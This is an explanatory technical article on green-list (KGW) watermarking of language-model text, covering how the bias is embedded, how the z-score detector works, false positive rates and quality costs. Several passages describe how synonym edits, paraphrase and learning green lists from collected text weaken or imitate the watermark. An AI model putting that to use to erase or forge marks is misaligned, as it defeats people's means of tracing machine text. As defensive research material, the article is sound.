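# Green-list watermarking of language model text: how the z-score detector works and why edits weaken it

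## What a green-list watermark is and what its detector tests

A green-list watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator of a language model builds into the model's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later test whether a text came from that model. Readers cannot see the pattern because it lies entirely in which of several suitable words the model picked, with no hidden characters or extra words. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe any text watermark as a pair of programs, a generator that embeds a message and a detector that recovers it. The basic green-list watermark has what they call a zero-bit message, meaning that the mark is either present or absent and carries no information about who asked for the text or when.

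Text watermarks are older than language models. The earlier schemes in the survey altered finished text in a pattern that encoded a message, for example by swapping words for synonyms or moving a phrase within a sentence. The result could read awkwardly because the rewriting program could do little to account for meaning. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a watermark can be added by influencing those picks as the model writes.

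### How a model picks the next word

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into these units. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the green-list scheme, put a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model takes all the tokens so far, including the user's prompt, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit marks a likelier continuation. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

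pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

Here lₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as large. The serving software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

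How much chance affects the next word depends on the sentence. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit and "sugary" would not. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a logit of 2, "sugary" has a logit of −4, and the rest of the vocabulary is ignored, softmax assigns just under 50% to each of the good words and about 0.1% to the bad one. The choice between "overcast" and "grey" hardly matters to the reader, so an operator can steer it with little loss of quality.

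At other positions, the watermark can barely influence the choice of token. In many collections of text, for example, "Obama" follows "Barack" nearly every time. Entropy measures this difference between positions. It is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. Under the standard definition, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split gives about 0.08 bits.

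Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out two problems with watermarking text at low-entropy positions. People and machines tend to write the same token there, so it is poor evidence of who wrote the text, and forcing a different token would damage the text. Some tokens in a marked text can therefore provide a good deal of evidence, while others provide almost none however the operator sets the watermark.

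### The idea, and a coin to test it with

At every position, a secret key and usually a few of the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a green list and a red list. The green share of the vocabulary, γ, is fixed in advance. The generator adds a small constant, the bias δ, to the logits of the green tokens before softmax. This makes a green token more likely to be chosen when several words would fit, but usually changes little when only one does. In text written without the key, about a share γ of the tokens are green. The detector recomputes the lists from the key, counts the green tokens and tests whether there are more than chance would explain.

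That last step is a hypothesis test, and a coin shows how it works. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads and flips it 100 times. The test begins with a null hypothesis, the unremarkable explanation that the tester would like to rule out, which in this case is that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 50 heads on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from that average, is √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. If the coin lands heads 65 times, the count is 15 above the average, or three standard deviations, so its z-score is 3. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give at least 65 heads, here between one and two in a thousand. (It is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common loaded coins are.)

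The tester needs a threshold for deciding that a coin is loaded. If the tester calls a coin loaded whenever it gives 62 heads or more, a fair coin will be wrongly called loaded about 1% of the time. This error is a false positive, and 1% is the false positive rate. A false negative is a loaded coin that stays under the threshold. The test's power is the share of loaded coins it detects.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a test with 100 flips and a threshold of 62 heads has a power of only about 38%. With 400 flips and a threshold of 224, which keeps the false positive rate near 1%, power rises to about 95%. This is because the expected surplus of heads over a fair coin quadruples, from 10 to 40, while the standard deviation only doubles.

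Watermarks are also easier to detect in longer text. OpenAI's textGrain watermark, released in October 2026, uses a different method from green lists, but its detector also works better on longer passages. At a target false positive rate of 1%, it detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

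Researchers often also report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they are. For the loaded coin with 100 flips, the AUC is about 0.92, yet the same test misses most loaded coins at a 1% false positive rate. A school or publisher that checks thousands of honest texts has to work at a low false positive rate, so power at that rate is more useful to them than the AUC.

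### What the detector can conclude

For a watermark, green tokens correspond to heads and γ to the one-half chance of heads. The null hypothesis in Kirchenbauer and colleagues is that the text was "generated with no knowledge of the red list rule". Text written by a person fits this hypothesis, and so does text from another company's model or from the same model with the watermark switched off. A low score is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

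The paper's opening example is a 36-token passage with a γ of 0.25. About 9 of the tokens would be green by chance, but the detector counted 28, which is more than seven standard deviations higher. The paper gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, using a bell-curve approximation that becomes unreliable this far from the average. An exact calculation for 36 independent tokens gives roughly 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still far too small for coincidence to be a plausible explanation.

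The generator must run alongside the model because it changes the logits at every step. The basic detector needs only the tokenizer, the key, the rule for turning the key into green lists, and γ. It doesn't need the model, the prompt or δ. Detection therefore takes little compute, and a company could publish its detector while keeping its model private. Publishing the key would also show everyone which tokens are green, so the paper describes a private mode as well, in which the operator keeps the key secret and answers queries through a controlled service.

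A high score links a text to a key, and hence to a model, but does not show how much the model contributed. Anthropic notes that its own watermark, which is of a different type, cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A green-list count has the same limit because it shows only that the text has more green tokens than expected by chance.

### Where the scheme came from

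Six researchers at the University of Maryland published the green-list scheme in January 2023. Many later papers call it KGW, after the first three authors, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Wen. Kirchenbauer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

At about the same time, Aaronson developed a different watermark while on leave at OpenAI, which he described in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). His scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the mechanism. The key and the preceding tokens assign each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The generator then picks the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for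 that token. Averaged over all possible keys, every token still appears with its original probability. KGW doesn't guarantee this, because its bias shifts the probabilities.

The large commercial deployments have followed Aaronson's principle more closely than KGW's. OpenAI never used his scheme, but in *Theory and AI Alignment* Aaronson calls the watermark in Google's Gemini "extremely similar" to it. Anthropic has adopted a version of Google's method for Claude. KGW is easier to study because its evidence is a count of green tokens, so one can work out by hand how changing a word affects the score.

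### How it differs from software that judges style

Watermark detection is different from the "AI detectors" that schools buy, though people often confuse them. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists the two as separate methods. Companies that sell AI detectors do not hold the model operator's watermark key, so their software has to infer authorship from clues in the prose. Anthropic gives the example of models using the word "quietly" more often than one might expect.

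Such a classifier depends on a gap between human and machine writing, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected that gap to narrow as models improved. They also worried that a classifier may wrongly flag people whose writing is unusual, including non-native speakers. Information Age reported that OpenAI shelved its own classifier in 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

A watermark detector avoids most of this trouble because the colours are unrelated to style, so a stiff or formulaic writer has no particular tendency to choose green tokens. Repetition is an exception, since a repeated phrase can receive the same colours each time and inflate the count. The KGW paper suggests scoring such a phrase only once. The false positive rate is better controlled, but the detector can recognise only text from a generator that used the matching key.

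### What happens when someone edits the text

People usually change what a model wrote by shortening it, correcting it or pasting parts of it into their own documents. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson expected his watermark to survive a few inserted or deleted words but not a paraphrase by another AI. A wide range of ordinary editing falls between those two cases, and some recent figures suggest that it can sharply reduce detection. The Chinese science journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reported tests of textGrain on 400-token texts. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

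Those percentages are for textGrain and do not transfer to KGW, but edits cause the same kind of loss in a KGW detector. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because replacing a token removes the evidence it provided. The loss can be greater when the green lists depend partly on preceding tokens. Changing one word then also changes the lists for the words just after it, and an unedited green token may turn red.

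The remaining possible cause is the detector's arithmetic. KGW gives every token the same weight, so "Obama" after "Barack" counts as much as a word that the model chose freely among fifty, or a word that an editor inserted. Newer detectors for sampling-based watermarks use unequal weights. Sander and colleagues give more weight to tokens at high-entropy positions, and Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, sets weights according to token probability. Whether a similar change would make edited green-list text detectable again depends on how quickly edits weaken the evidence and how much of that loss is due to equal weighting.

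## Embedding the watermark during generation

A KGW watermark adds the evidence its detector counts by slightly changing how the model picks each token. The green list does not depend on the logits, so the detector can rebuild it without the model.

### One generation step

The context width h is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. For every token it writes, the software goes through the same steps:

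1. The model reads the prompt and the text so far and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The software feeds the last h tokens and the secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a number. The number looks random, but the same tokens and key always give the same one.
3. This number becomes the seed, or starting value, of a random number generator. The seed determines everything the random number generator will output.
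4. The software uses that output to shuffle the vocabulary, then colours the first part of it, a share γ, green and the rest red.
5. It adds the bias δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red logits alone.
6. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.
7. The software draws the next token according to these probabilities, appends it and returns to step 1.

The detector later repeats steps 2 to 4 on the finished text. If token k is green, its probability after step 6 is

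p̂ₖ = exp(lₖ + δ) / (Σ_red exp(lᵢ) + Σ_green exp(lᵢ + δ))

and if it is red, its probability is exp(lₖ) divided by the same sum. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, a study of watermarks in medical text, write the rule more compactly as q ∝ p·exp(δg), where p is the old probability, q is the new one, and g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one.

The bias thus multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If the green tokens together had probability P before the bias, afterwards they have

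P′ = e^δ P / (1 + (e^δ − 1)P)

With δ = 2, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4.

### Hard and soft rules

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a simpler "hard" rule. It splits the vocabulary into equal halves and forbids the red half, so a marked text contains no red tokens. A writer without the key would avoid red tokens T times in a row with probability 1/2^T, which is one in 65,536 for 16 tokens.

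The hard rule causes problems where only one continuation makes sense. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model has to write something else. If the list depends only on the preceding token, it is the same every time "Barack" appears, so the model could never write "Barack Obama" under that key. The same would happen to about half of all fixed phrases, and to code, where a misplaced token can stop a program from running.

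"KGW" usually refers to the soft rule, which uses a finite δ. This rule makes red tokens less likely without forbidding them, and it approaches the hard rule as δ grows without limit.

### A vocabulary of six tokens

A toy vocabulary of six tokens shows how much the soft rule's effect varies between positions. Let γ be 0.5, so that three tokens are green, and let δ be 2.

At the first position, the model assigns all six tokens the same probability, 0.167. The bias raises the probability of each green token to 0.294 and lowers that of each red token to 0.040. At the second position, "Obama" has a probability of 0.97 and the other five tokens have 0.006 each, so the effect of the bias depends on whether "Obama" is green or red.

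| Position | Green probability before | Green probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, any three tokens green | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| "Obama" at 0.97 and red | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| "Obama" at 0.97 and green | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| "Obama" at 0.97, average over both colours | 0.500 | 0.558 |

Across many keys, the token chosen at the flat position is green 88% of the time, compared with only 56% at the "Obama" position. Chance alone would give 50%, so the flat position's surplus is more than six times as large, though KGW gives both tokens the same weight.

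The table also shows that the watermark can displace even a near-certain token. When "Obama" is red, its probability falls from 0.97 to 0.87, so the chance of a wrong word rises from 3% to 13%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the soft rule as "almost ignoring" the watermark at such positions. That description fits a token at 0.999 better, since its probability drops only to 0.995. It also fits when the software always takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing at random, because the logit of "Obama" is about 5.1 above the others and a bias of 2 is too small to change which token is highest.

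### Spike entropy

To predict how strongly the bias can act, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed a measure of how far one or a few tokens dominate the distribution. They defined the spike entropy of a probability distribution p as

S(p, z) = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + z pₖ)

The number z, which they call the modulus, depends on the watermark's settings:

z = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, z is about 0.76. The denominator 1 + z pₖ shrinks the contribution of tokens that are already likely. Such a token gains little from being green, because the bias raises the sum in the softmax denominator by almost the same factor as the token's own term.

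Spike entropy ranges from 1/(1 + z), when one token has all the probability, to N/(N + z), when all N tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. With the settings above, the minimum is 0.57 and the maximum for a real vocabulary is almost 1. In the six-token example, the flat position has a spike entropy of 0.89, the maximum for six tokens, and the "Obama" position has 0.59.

Standard entropy would be a poorer guide than spike entropy to how much the bias raises the green probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 and 50,000 others share the rest equally. The standard entropy is about 8.8 bits, the same as for an even choice among roughly 450 tokens. With the same γ and δ, the bias lifts the average green probability to about 0.88 for the even choice but only 0.83 for the distribution with the spike. The spike entropy also differs, at 1.00 for the even choice and 0.86 for the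 distribution with the spike.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured an average spike entropy of 0.81 over about 500 news-style passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model that Meta released in 2022. Individual passages ranged from about 0.58 to 0.88. The lowest were mostly memorised or formulaic text, such as a sports interview that the model reproduced almost word for word. A passage's average spike entropy sets a lower limit on its expected number of green tokens.

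### Which tokens determine the list

The original experiments used only the preceding token, so h = 1. A follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), named this scheme LeftHash. It is simple, but each vocabulary token always has the same green list under a given key. Anyone who collects enough watermarked text can therefore learn part of a common token's list by finding which words follow it more often than expected.

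A wider context makes this kind of counting much harder because each combination of preceding tokens has its own list and appears only rarely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that tabulating every list by brute force takes |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h is the number of preceding tokens used as context. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion with one token of context and 125 trillion with two. They still suggested using no more than two or three tokens of context, since changing one word can alter the lists for all h tokens after it.

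SelfHash is an attempt to get the secrecy of a wide context without that weakness. Its seed depends partly on the candidate, the token whose colour the software is trying to determine. In the version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, with h = 4, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The software hashes each of the four preceding tokens separately with the key and keeps the smallest of the four numbers.
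2. It multiplies this number by a hash of the candidate. The product is the candidate's own seed.
3. It shuffles the vocabulary with that seed and takes the first part, a share γ, as a temporary green list.
4. If the candidate appears in its own temporary list, it counts as green and receives the bias.

Because step 1 takes a minimum, only one of the four preceding tokens affects the seed, so altering one of them changes the seed only about a quarter of the time. An outsider cannot tell which of the four is used. Each seed comes from a pair of tokens, so there are only |V|² possible seeds, the same number as for an ordinary two-token context. Much of SelfHash's secrecy therefore comes from hiding which pair is in use.

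The method had a slightly different form in the first KGW paper. The software started with the most likely token and worked down the ranking until it found a green one. If no green token had a logit within δ of the top logit, the software wrote the most likely token even though it was red. In that form, δ limits how far the software may search, and nothing is added to the logits.

SelfHash is slow because every candidate token needs its own shuffle. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore tested only the 40 tokens with the highest logits at each step, reasoning that a bias on the rest would rarely matter. Even so, SelfHash is slow with the vocabulary sizes of current models. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) found that it added 57% to the generation time for a single request and 869% for a batch of 16 on Qwen2-7B, which has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

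Ceppi and Sanchez replace the shuffle with a separate weighted coin flip for each token, which comes up green with probability γ. The length of the green list then varies slightly from step to step, but they prove that the green count in unmarked text keeps the same mean and variance. In their tests, the AUC differed from that of the original method by no more than 0.01, and the added generation time fell below 1%. The coin flips are fast enough to cover the whole vocabulary, which removes the 40-token limit. They argue that this limit weakens the signal where many words would fit, but they tested their full-vocabulary version only for speed.

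The choice of context also affects how the text reads. LeftHash always favours the same successors after a given word, so a strong bias makes the model repeat itself. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the least varied text at small context widths. SelfHash with h = 4 produced about as much variety as LeftHash, because the minimum rule often picks the same token at several positions in a row. Some later schemes use one fixed list or a list based on meaning, instead of relying on the exact preceding tokens.

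### What the bias costs in quality

The bias harms text quality most at positions of moderate entropy. If all tokens are equally good, choosing one over another does not affect quality, and if one token has all the probability, the bias cannot change which token is chosen.

Between those extremes, the bias can make a clearly worse word the most likely choice. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.70, a second word 0.20 and four others 0.025 each. If the first word is red, and the second word and two of the others are green, a δ of 2 lowers the first word's probability to 0.27 and raises the second's to 0.57. The order reverses because the gap between their logits, about 1.25, is smaller than δ.

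Researchers usually measure the cost as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that a second, larger model would have had to choose between at each step. Higher values mean that the text surprises that model more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded from OPT-1.3B that the loss was negligible at moderate settings. Their published samples fit the theory at the low end, where the memorised sports interview scored 1.05 without the watermark and 1.04 with it. Ceppi and Sanchez repeated the measurement on Qwen3-8B with 500 prompts per setting. Unmarked text had a perplexity of about 5.4, and KGW raised it by the following amounts:

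| Bias δ | LeftHash, γ = 0.5 | LeftHash, γ = 0.25 | SelfHash, γ = 0.5 | SelfHash, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 4.01 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 7.16 |
| 10 | 6.63 | 11.2 | 7.66 | 10.6 |

A δ of 2 therefore raises perplexity by about a fifth to a quarter, which is modest but not negligible, and a δ of 5 roughly doubles it. Perplexity can also miss damage, since repetitive text is easy to predict. With a δ of 10, SelfHash had a lower perplexity under KGW's original hash function than under a replacement that Ceppi and Sanchez tried, but the text was much more repetitive. Text generated with the original hash function scored 0.40 on their diversity measure, compared with 0.62 for the replacement and 0.70 for unmarked text.

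Factual accuracy is a harder test than fluency because a fluent sentence can contain the wrong date. An early check by Kirchenbauer and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy. Llama 2 7B got 52.3% of 1,000 trivia questions right without a watermark, 51.7% with LeftHash and 52.4% with SelfHash. But the answers were short and predictable, and their average z-score was below 1, so they had barely been watermarked.

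Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, avoided this problem by fixing the detection rate and adjusting the bias to reach it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B passages that contained the answers to 1,000 questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, a KGW mark strong enough for 50% power lowered factual accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The loss was 12.9 points at 90% power and 22.3 points at 98%. These figures are probably close to a worst case for KGW. The unmarked answers had a perplexity of only 1.45, which means the model had little choice of tokens, so the bias has to be very strong for a detector to find the mark.

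Part of the loss comes from the bias on the factual token itself, as with a red "Obama". The rest comes from earlier tokens. If the watermark leads the model to write "session" instead of "meeting", for example, the model continues from a slightly different sentence. Ye and colleagues found that it then attends less to the part of the passage that holds the answer. When they exempted names, dates and numbers from the bias and strengthened it elsewhere to restore 90% power, the loss shrank from 12.9 points to 2.4. The remaining errors were more common later in the answer.

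Watermarking may also damage a model's explanation even when the answer is right. Rieff and colleagues set KGW to detect at least 99% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate and tested it on medical exam questions. The accuracy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell by only 0.7 points, but the share of its responses that had the right answer and at least one flaw in the text rose from 11.4% to about 21%. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points for OpenBioLLM-70B, which is specialised for medicine, but stayed stable for the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B.

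Sometimes the choice of context causes the harm. *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023) tested 7-billion-parameter models of that time on classification tasks where every prompt ended with the same word, such as "Answer:". Under LeftHash, the possible labels have the same colours for every question, so the watermark pushes the model towards the same label each time. Averaged over keys, the models lost 10–20% of their advantage over guessing, and under the least favourable colouring some of them lost nearly all of it.

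An operator can avoid some of these drawbacks by varying δ, since the detector does not use it. For models that reason at length before they answer, Rieff and colleagues found that marking only the final answer left quality unchanged, while marking the reasoning as well made the output 36–69% longer at a δ of 5. An operator could also lower δ for code or for passages full of numbers. However, a KGW detector would still count the tokens written without the bias, which are green only at the rate expected by chance.

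## Scoring a text: the green count, the z-score and the threshold

The detector receives a finished text and has no record of how the model chose each word. With the key, it can recover the colour of each token, and it turns those colours into one score:

1. It normalises the text so that extra spaces and similar differences do not change the hashes.
2. It cuts the text into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
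3. For each token, it hashes the h preceding tokens with the key and rebuilds the green list for that position. The first h tokens lack a full context, so it leaves them out.
4. It marks the token 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red.
5. It adds up the marks to get the green count G. T is the number of tokens it has marked.
6. It computes the z-score, z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).
7. It flags the text if z is above a threshold that the operator chose in advance.

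### Where the formula comes from

The formula in step 6 follows from the null hypothesis that the writer knew nothing about the green lists. The writer's choice of a token then doesn't depend on its colour, so the token is green with probability γ. If its mark x is 1 when it is green and 0 otherwise, the mean of x is γ. Because x² = x, the variance is γ − γ², or γ(1 − γ).

The green count G is the sum of T such marks. If the marks are independent, their means and variances add, so G has a mean of γT and a variance of γ(1 − γ)T. Subtracting this mean from G and dividing by the standard deviation gives the formula. A sum of many independent marks roughly follows a bell curve, so the z-scores of unmarked texts should be close to a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

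In this argument the text is fixed and the key is random. The formula describes the scores that one text would get under many different keys, so it does not require people to choose their words at random.

Writing the numerator as Σ(x − γ) shows that all tokens are weighted equally. Every green token adds 1 − γ and every red token subtracts γ, whether the model had fifty good options or only one. Position has no effect either, so thirty green tokens in a row count the same as thirty scattered through a long document, although the unbroken run might well be a pasted paragraph. In a text of fixed length, each token that changes from green to red lowers z by 1/√(γ(1 − γ)T), which is 0.14 for 200 tokens and a γ of 0.5.

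For example, the 36-token passage that opens the KGW paper has 28 green tokens, where 9 were expected. The variance is 36 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 6.75 and the standard deviation is 2.60, so z is 19/2.60, or 7.31. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report 7.4. The difference is slightly too large to be explained by rounding, but it doesn't change the detection result.

### Setting the threshold

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a z-score threshold of 4 in their main examples. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 with a probability of 0.000032, so the detector should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. For an unmarked 200-token text with a γ of 0.5, the mean green count is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so a text needs at least 129 green tokens to exceed the threshold. The marked passages in their test averaged 159.5. A 1% false positive rate would correspond to a threshold of only 2.33,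 or at least 117 green tokens.

These rates come from the bell curve, which is only an approximation. Under the null hypothesis, the green count follows a binomial distribution, so the exact p-value for a count of g is

P(G ≥ g) = Σ C(T, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs from k = g to T, and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of T. The table gives the exact false positive rate for a threshold of 4, which should be 3.2 per 100,000 according to the bell curve.

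| Tokens scored | γ | Green tokens needed | Exact false positives per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 19 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 13 | 18 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 129 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 75 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 305 | 4.8 |

When γ is 0.25, the binomial distribution has a longer upper tail than the bell curve. The true false-positive rate is about twice the rate calculated from the bell curve at 200 tokens and nearly six times at 20. The error grows with distance from the mean, which is why the bell-curve p-value for the 36-token passage was so far off. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced the z-score with the exact binomial p-value, which a computer can calculate just as easily.

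### Repeated phrases

The exact test still assumes that the colours are independent, which repetition violates because the same token after the same context always has the same colour. Suppose a person writes a 200-token text in which 40 of the scored tokens are the same token after the same context, as in a long bulleted list. With a γ of 0.25, there is a one-in-four chance that all 40 are green. If they are, the expected green count is 80 instead of 50, which gives a z of 4.9. About one key in five would put this text over a threshold of 4.

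Early tests were too small to measure the false positive rate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used about 500 texts per setting and never saw more than one false positive. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, the expected number in 500 texts is 0.016, so even a rate 30 times higher would usually produce no false positives.

In a much larger check, Fernandez and colleagues scored 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, in many languages, under ten keys each, which gave a million tests for every context width. The z-score produced far more false positives than the theory predicts. In one extreme case, a short article about Nesothrips, a genus of insects, ended in a long run of repeated formatting tokens. With two tokens of context, its p-value was 10⁻²¹, although no watermarked model had written it.

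The problem was smaller with wider contexts, since longer sequences of tokens repeat less often. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that a z-score detector would need a context width well above 8 to give reliable p-values. Such a wide context would make the watermark fragile to edits.

Scoring each combination of context and token only once lets the operator keep the context short. The detector skips repeated combinations, so they add to neither the green count nor T. Fernandez and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that skips a token whenever its context has appeared before, but the looser rule leaves more tokens to score and so detects more marked texts. With the looser rule and the exact test, the measured false positive rates matched the theoretical ones at every context width except h = 0, where they remained slightly too high.

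Skipping repeats can also make marked text easier to detect. A repeated phrase is often predictable, so the bias has little effect on it, and leaving it out raises the share of green tokens among those counted. The rule effectively gives repeated tokens a weight of zero, an early exception to KGW's equal weights.

### When one key is worse than average

The null hypothesis describes one text under many keys, but an operator usually scores many texts with one key. The difference matters most when h = 0, because a single green list then applies everywhere and a common word such as "the" has the same colour in every text. If the key happens to make many common words green, it raises the score of almost every text in that language, even if the detector skips repeats within each text.

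Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, measured the effect by scoring 10,000 unmarked 200-token news passages under 100 different keys. The nominal false positive rate was 1%. The worst key flagged 17% of the passages with a single fixed list, 1.7% with one token of context and 1.1% with two. They advise against correcting a bad key by moving its threshold, because the right threshold would then depend on the kind of text.

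Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026), three members of the same group, turned this problem into a formal requirement in *AutoMark*, a project in which AI agents designed new watermarks. They distinguish two ways a detector can be reliable. A detector is "sound over the key" if, for any fixed text, the chance of drawing a key that gives a p-value of α or less is at most α. It is "sound given a key" if, for any fixed distribution of unmarked texts, the chance of drawing a key whose false positive rate exceeds α is at most a small number β.

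A deliberately bad watermark illustrates the difference. The key divides the vocabulary into 100 classes, and the detector flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Averaged over keys, the detector flags human writing at most 1% of the time. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing.

An operator can make any detector that meets the first condition meet the second by multiplying its p-values by 1/β. With β at 5%, the factor is 20, so a z of 4 would count as a p-value of about 0.0006 instead of 0.00003. The detector then misses more marked texts. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen and colleagues evaluated configurations of Aaronson's scheme and of SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, and both failed the check.

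### Fixed list sizes, tokenizers and multiple tests

KGW's shuffle makes every green list exactly the same length, which introduces a slight dependence between colours. If one token is green, there is one fewer green place for the others, just as drawing an ace from a pack makes the next card less likely to be an ace. In an appendix to the diffusion paper, Gloaguen and colleagues show that two tokens on the same list have a covariance of −γ(1 − γ)/(|V| − 1), where |V| is the vocabulary size. The variance of the green count is therefore

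γ(1 − γ)T × [1 − Σ(n² − n) / (T(|V| − 1))]

where n is the number of scored tokens that share a given list, and the sum runs over all lists.

The z-scores visibly depart from the bell curve with a toy vocabulary of 15 tokens, but the effect is negligible for a real vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the variance falls by only 0.4% even if 200 different tokens all share one list. The error is also conservative, because the true variance is smaller than the formula assumes. The separate coin flips that Ceppi and Sanchez use to speed up generation remove the dependence.

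A tokenizer mismatch affects marked text, and its effect is much larger. If the detector splits the text into different tokens from the generator's, it hashes different contexts and looks up different tokens, so the colours it finds are unrelated to the ones the generator favoured, and the score drifts towards 0. Small formatting changes can cause this locally. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, replacing the line break before the name "Verrilius" with a space changes how the tokenizer divides the name. Unmarked text does not become more likely to be flagged, because its tokens are green with probability γ however the detector splits the text.

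Running several tests on one document raises the false positive rate. For example, an operator might use many keys and test a text against each one. If the detector tries 20 keys, each with a 1% false positive rate, and reports the best match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives a bound on this error, which rises with the number of keys and falls with the length of the text.

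The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest it for detectors with several keys and expect only a minor loss of power. For a detector that tries every position where a watermark might begin, *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) converts the smallest p-value, p, to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of positions. If the smallest of 200 p-values is 0.000032, the corrected value is about 0.006. A detector that searches a document for its greenest passage needs a similar correction.

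### What a verdict means

A high z-score is evidence against the null hypothesis and indicates that some of the text was written using the green lists. The marked model most likely wrote that material, but the person who submitted the text may only have quoted it. Someone who has worked out the lists could also imitate the watermark, which is a particular risk with a single fixed list.

Because z depends on both the strength of the signal and the length of the text, very different texts can get the same score. With a γ of 0.5, a 100-token text with 70 green tokens has a z of 4, and so does a 10,000-token text with 5,200 green tokens. In the longer text, the watermarked part may be only a few pages.

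A low score is no evidence of human authorship, partly because watermarked text can also score low if it is too short, too heavily edited or too predictable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show two watermarked texts that scored low because they were too predictable. The memorised sports interview had a z-score of −1.13, and an ice hockey report full of dates and times scored 2.40.

The chance that a high-scoring text is actually marked also depends on how common marked text is. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 100 contain marked text, and its detector has 90% power at a 1% false positive rate. It will flag about 90 of the marked essays and 99 of the other 9,900, so slightly more than half of the flagged essays will contain no marked text. With a threshold of z = 4, the expected number of false positives falls to about 0.3, so nearly every flag will be correct even if power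 drops to 70%.

This calculation assumes that the false positive rates are accurate. If the university's detector used a single fixed list and a key as bad as the worst one in the diffusion paper, its false positive rate would be 17% instead of the nominal 1%, and it would wrongly flag about 1,680 essays.

### What outsiders can test without the key

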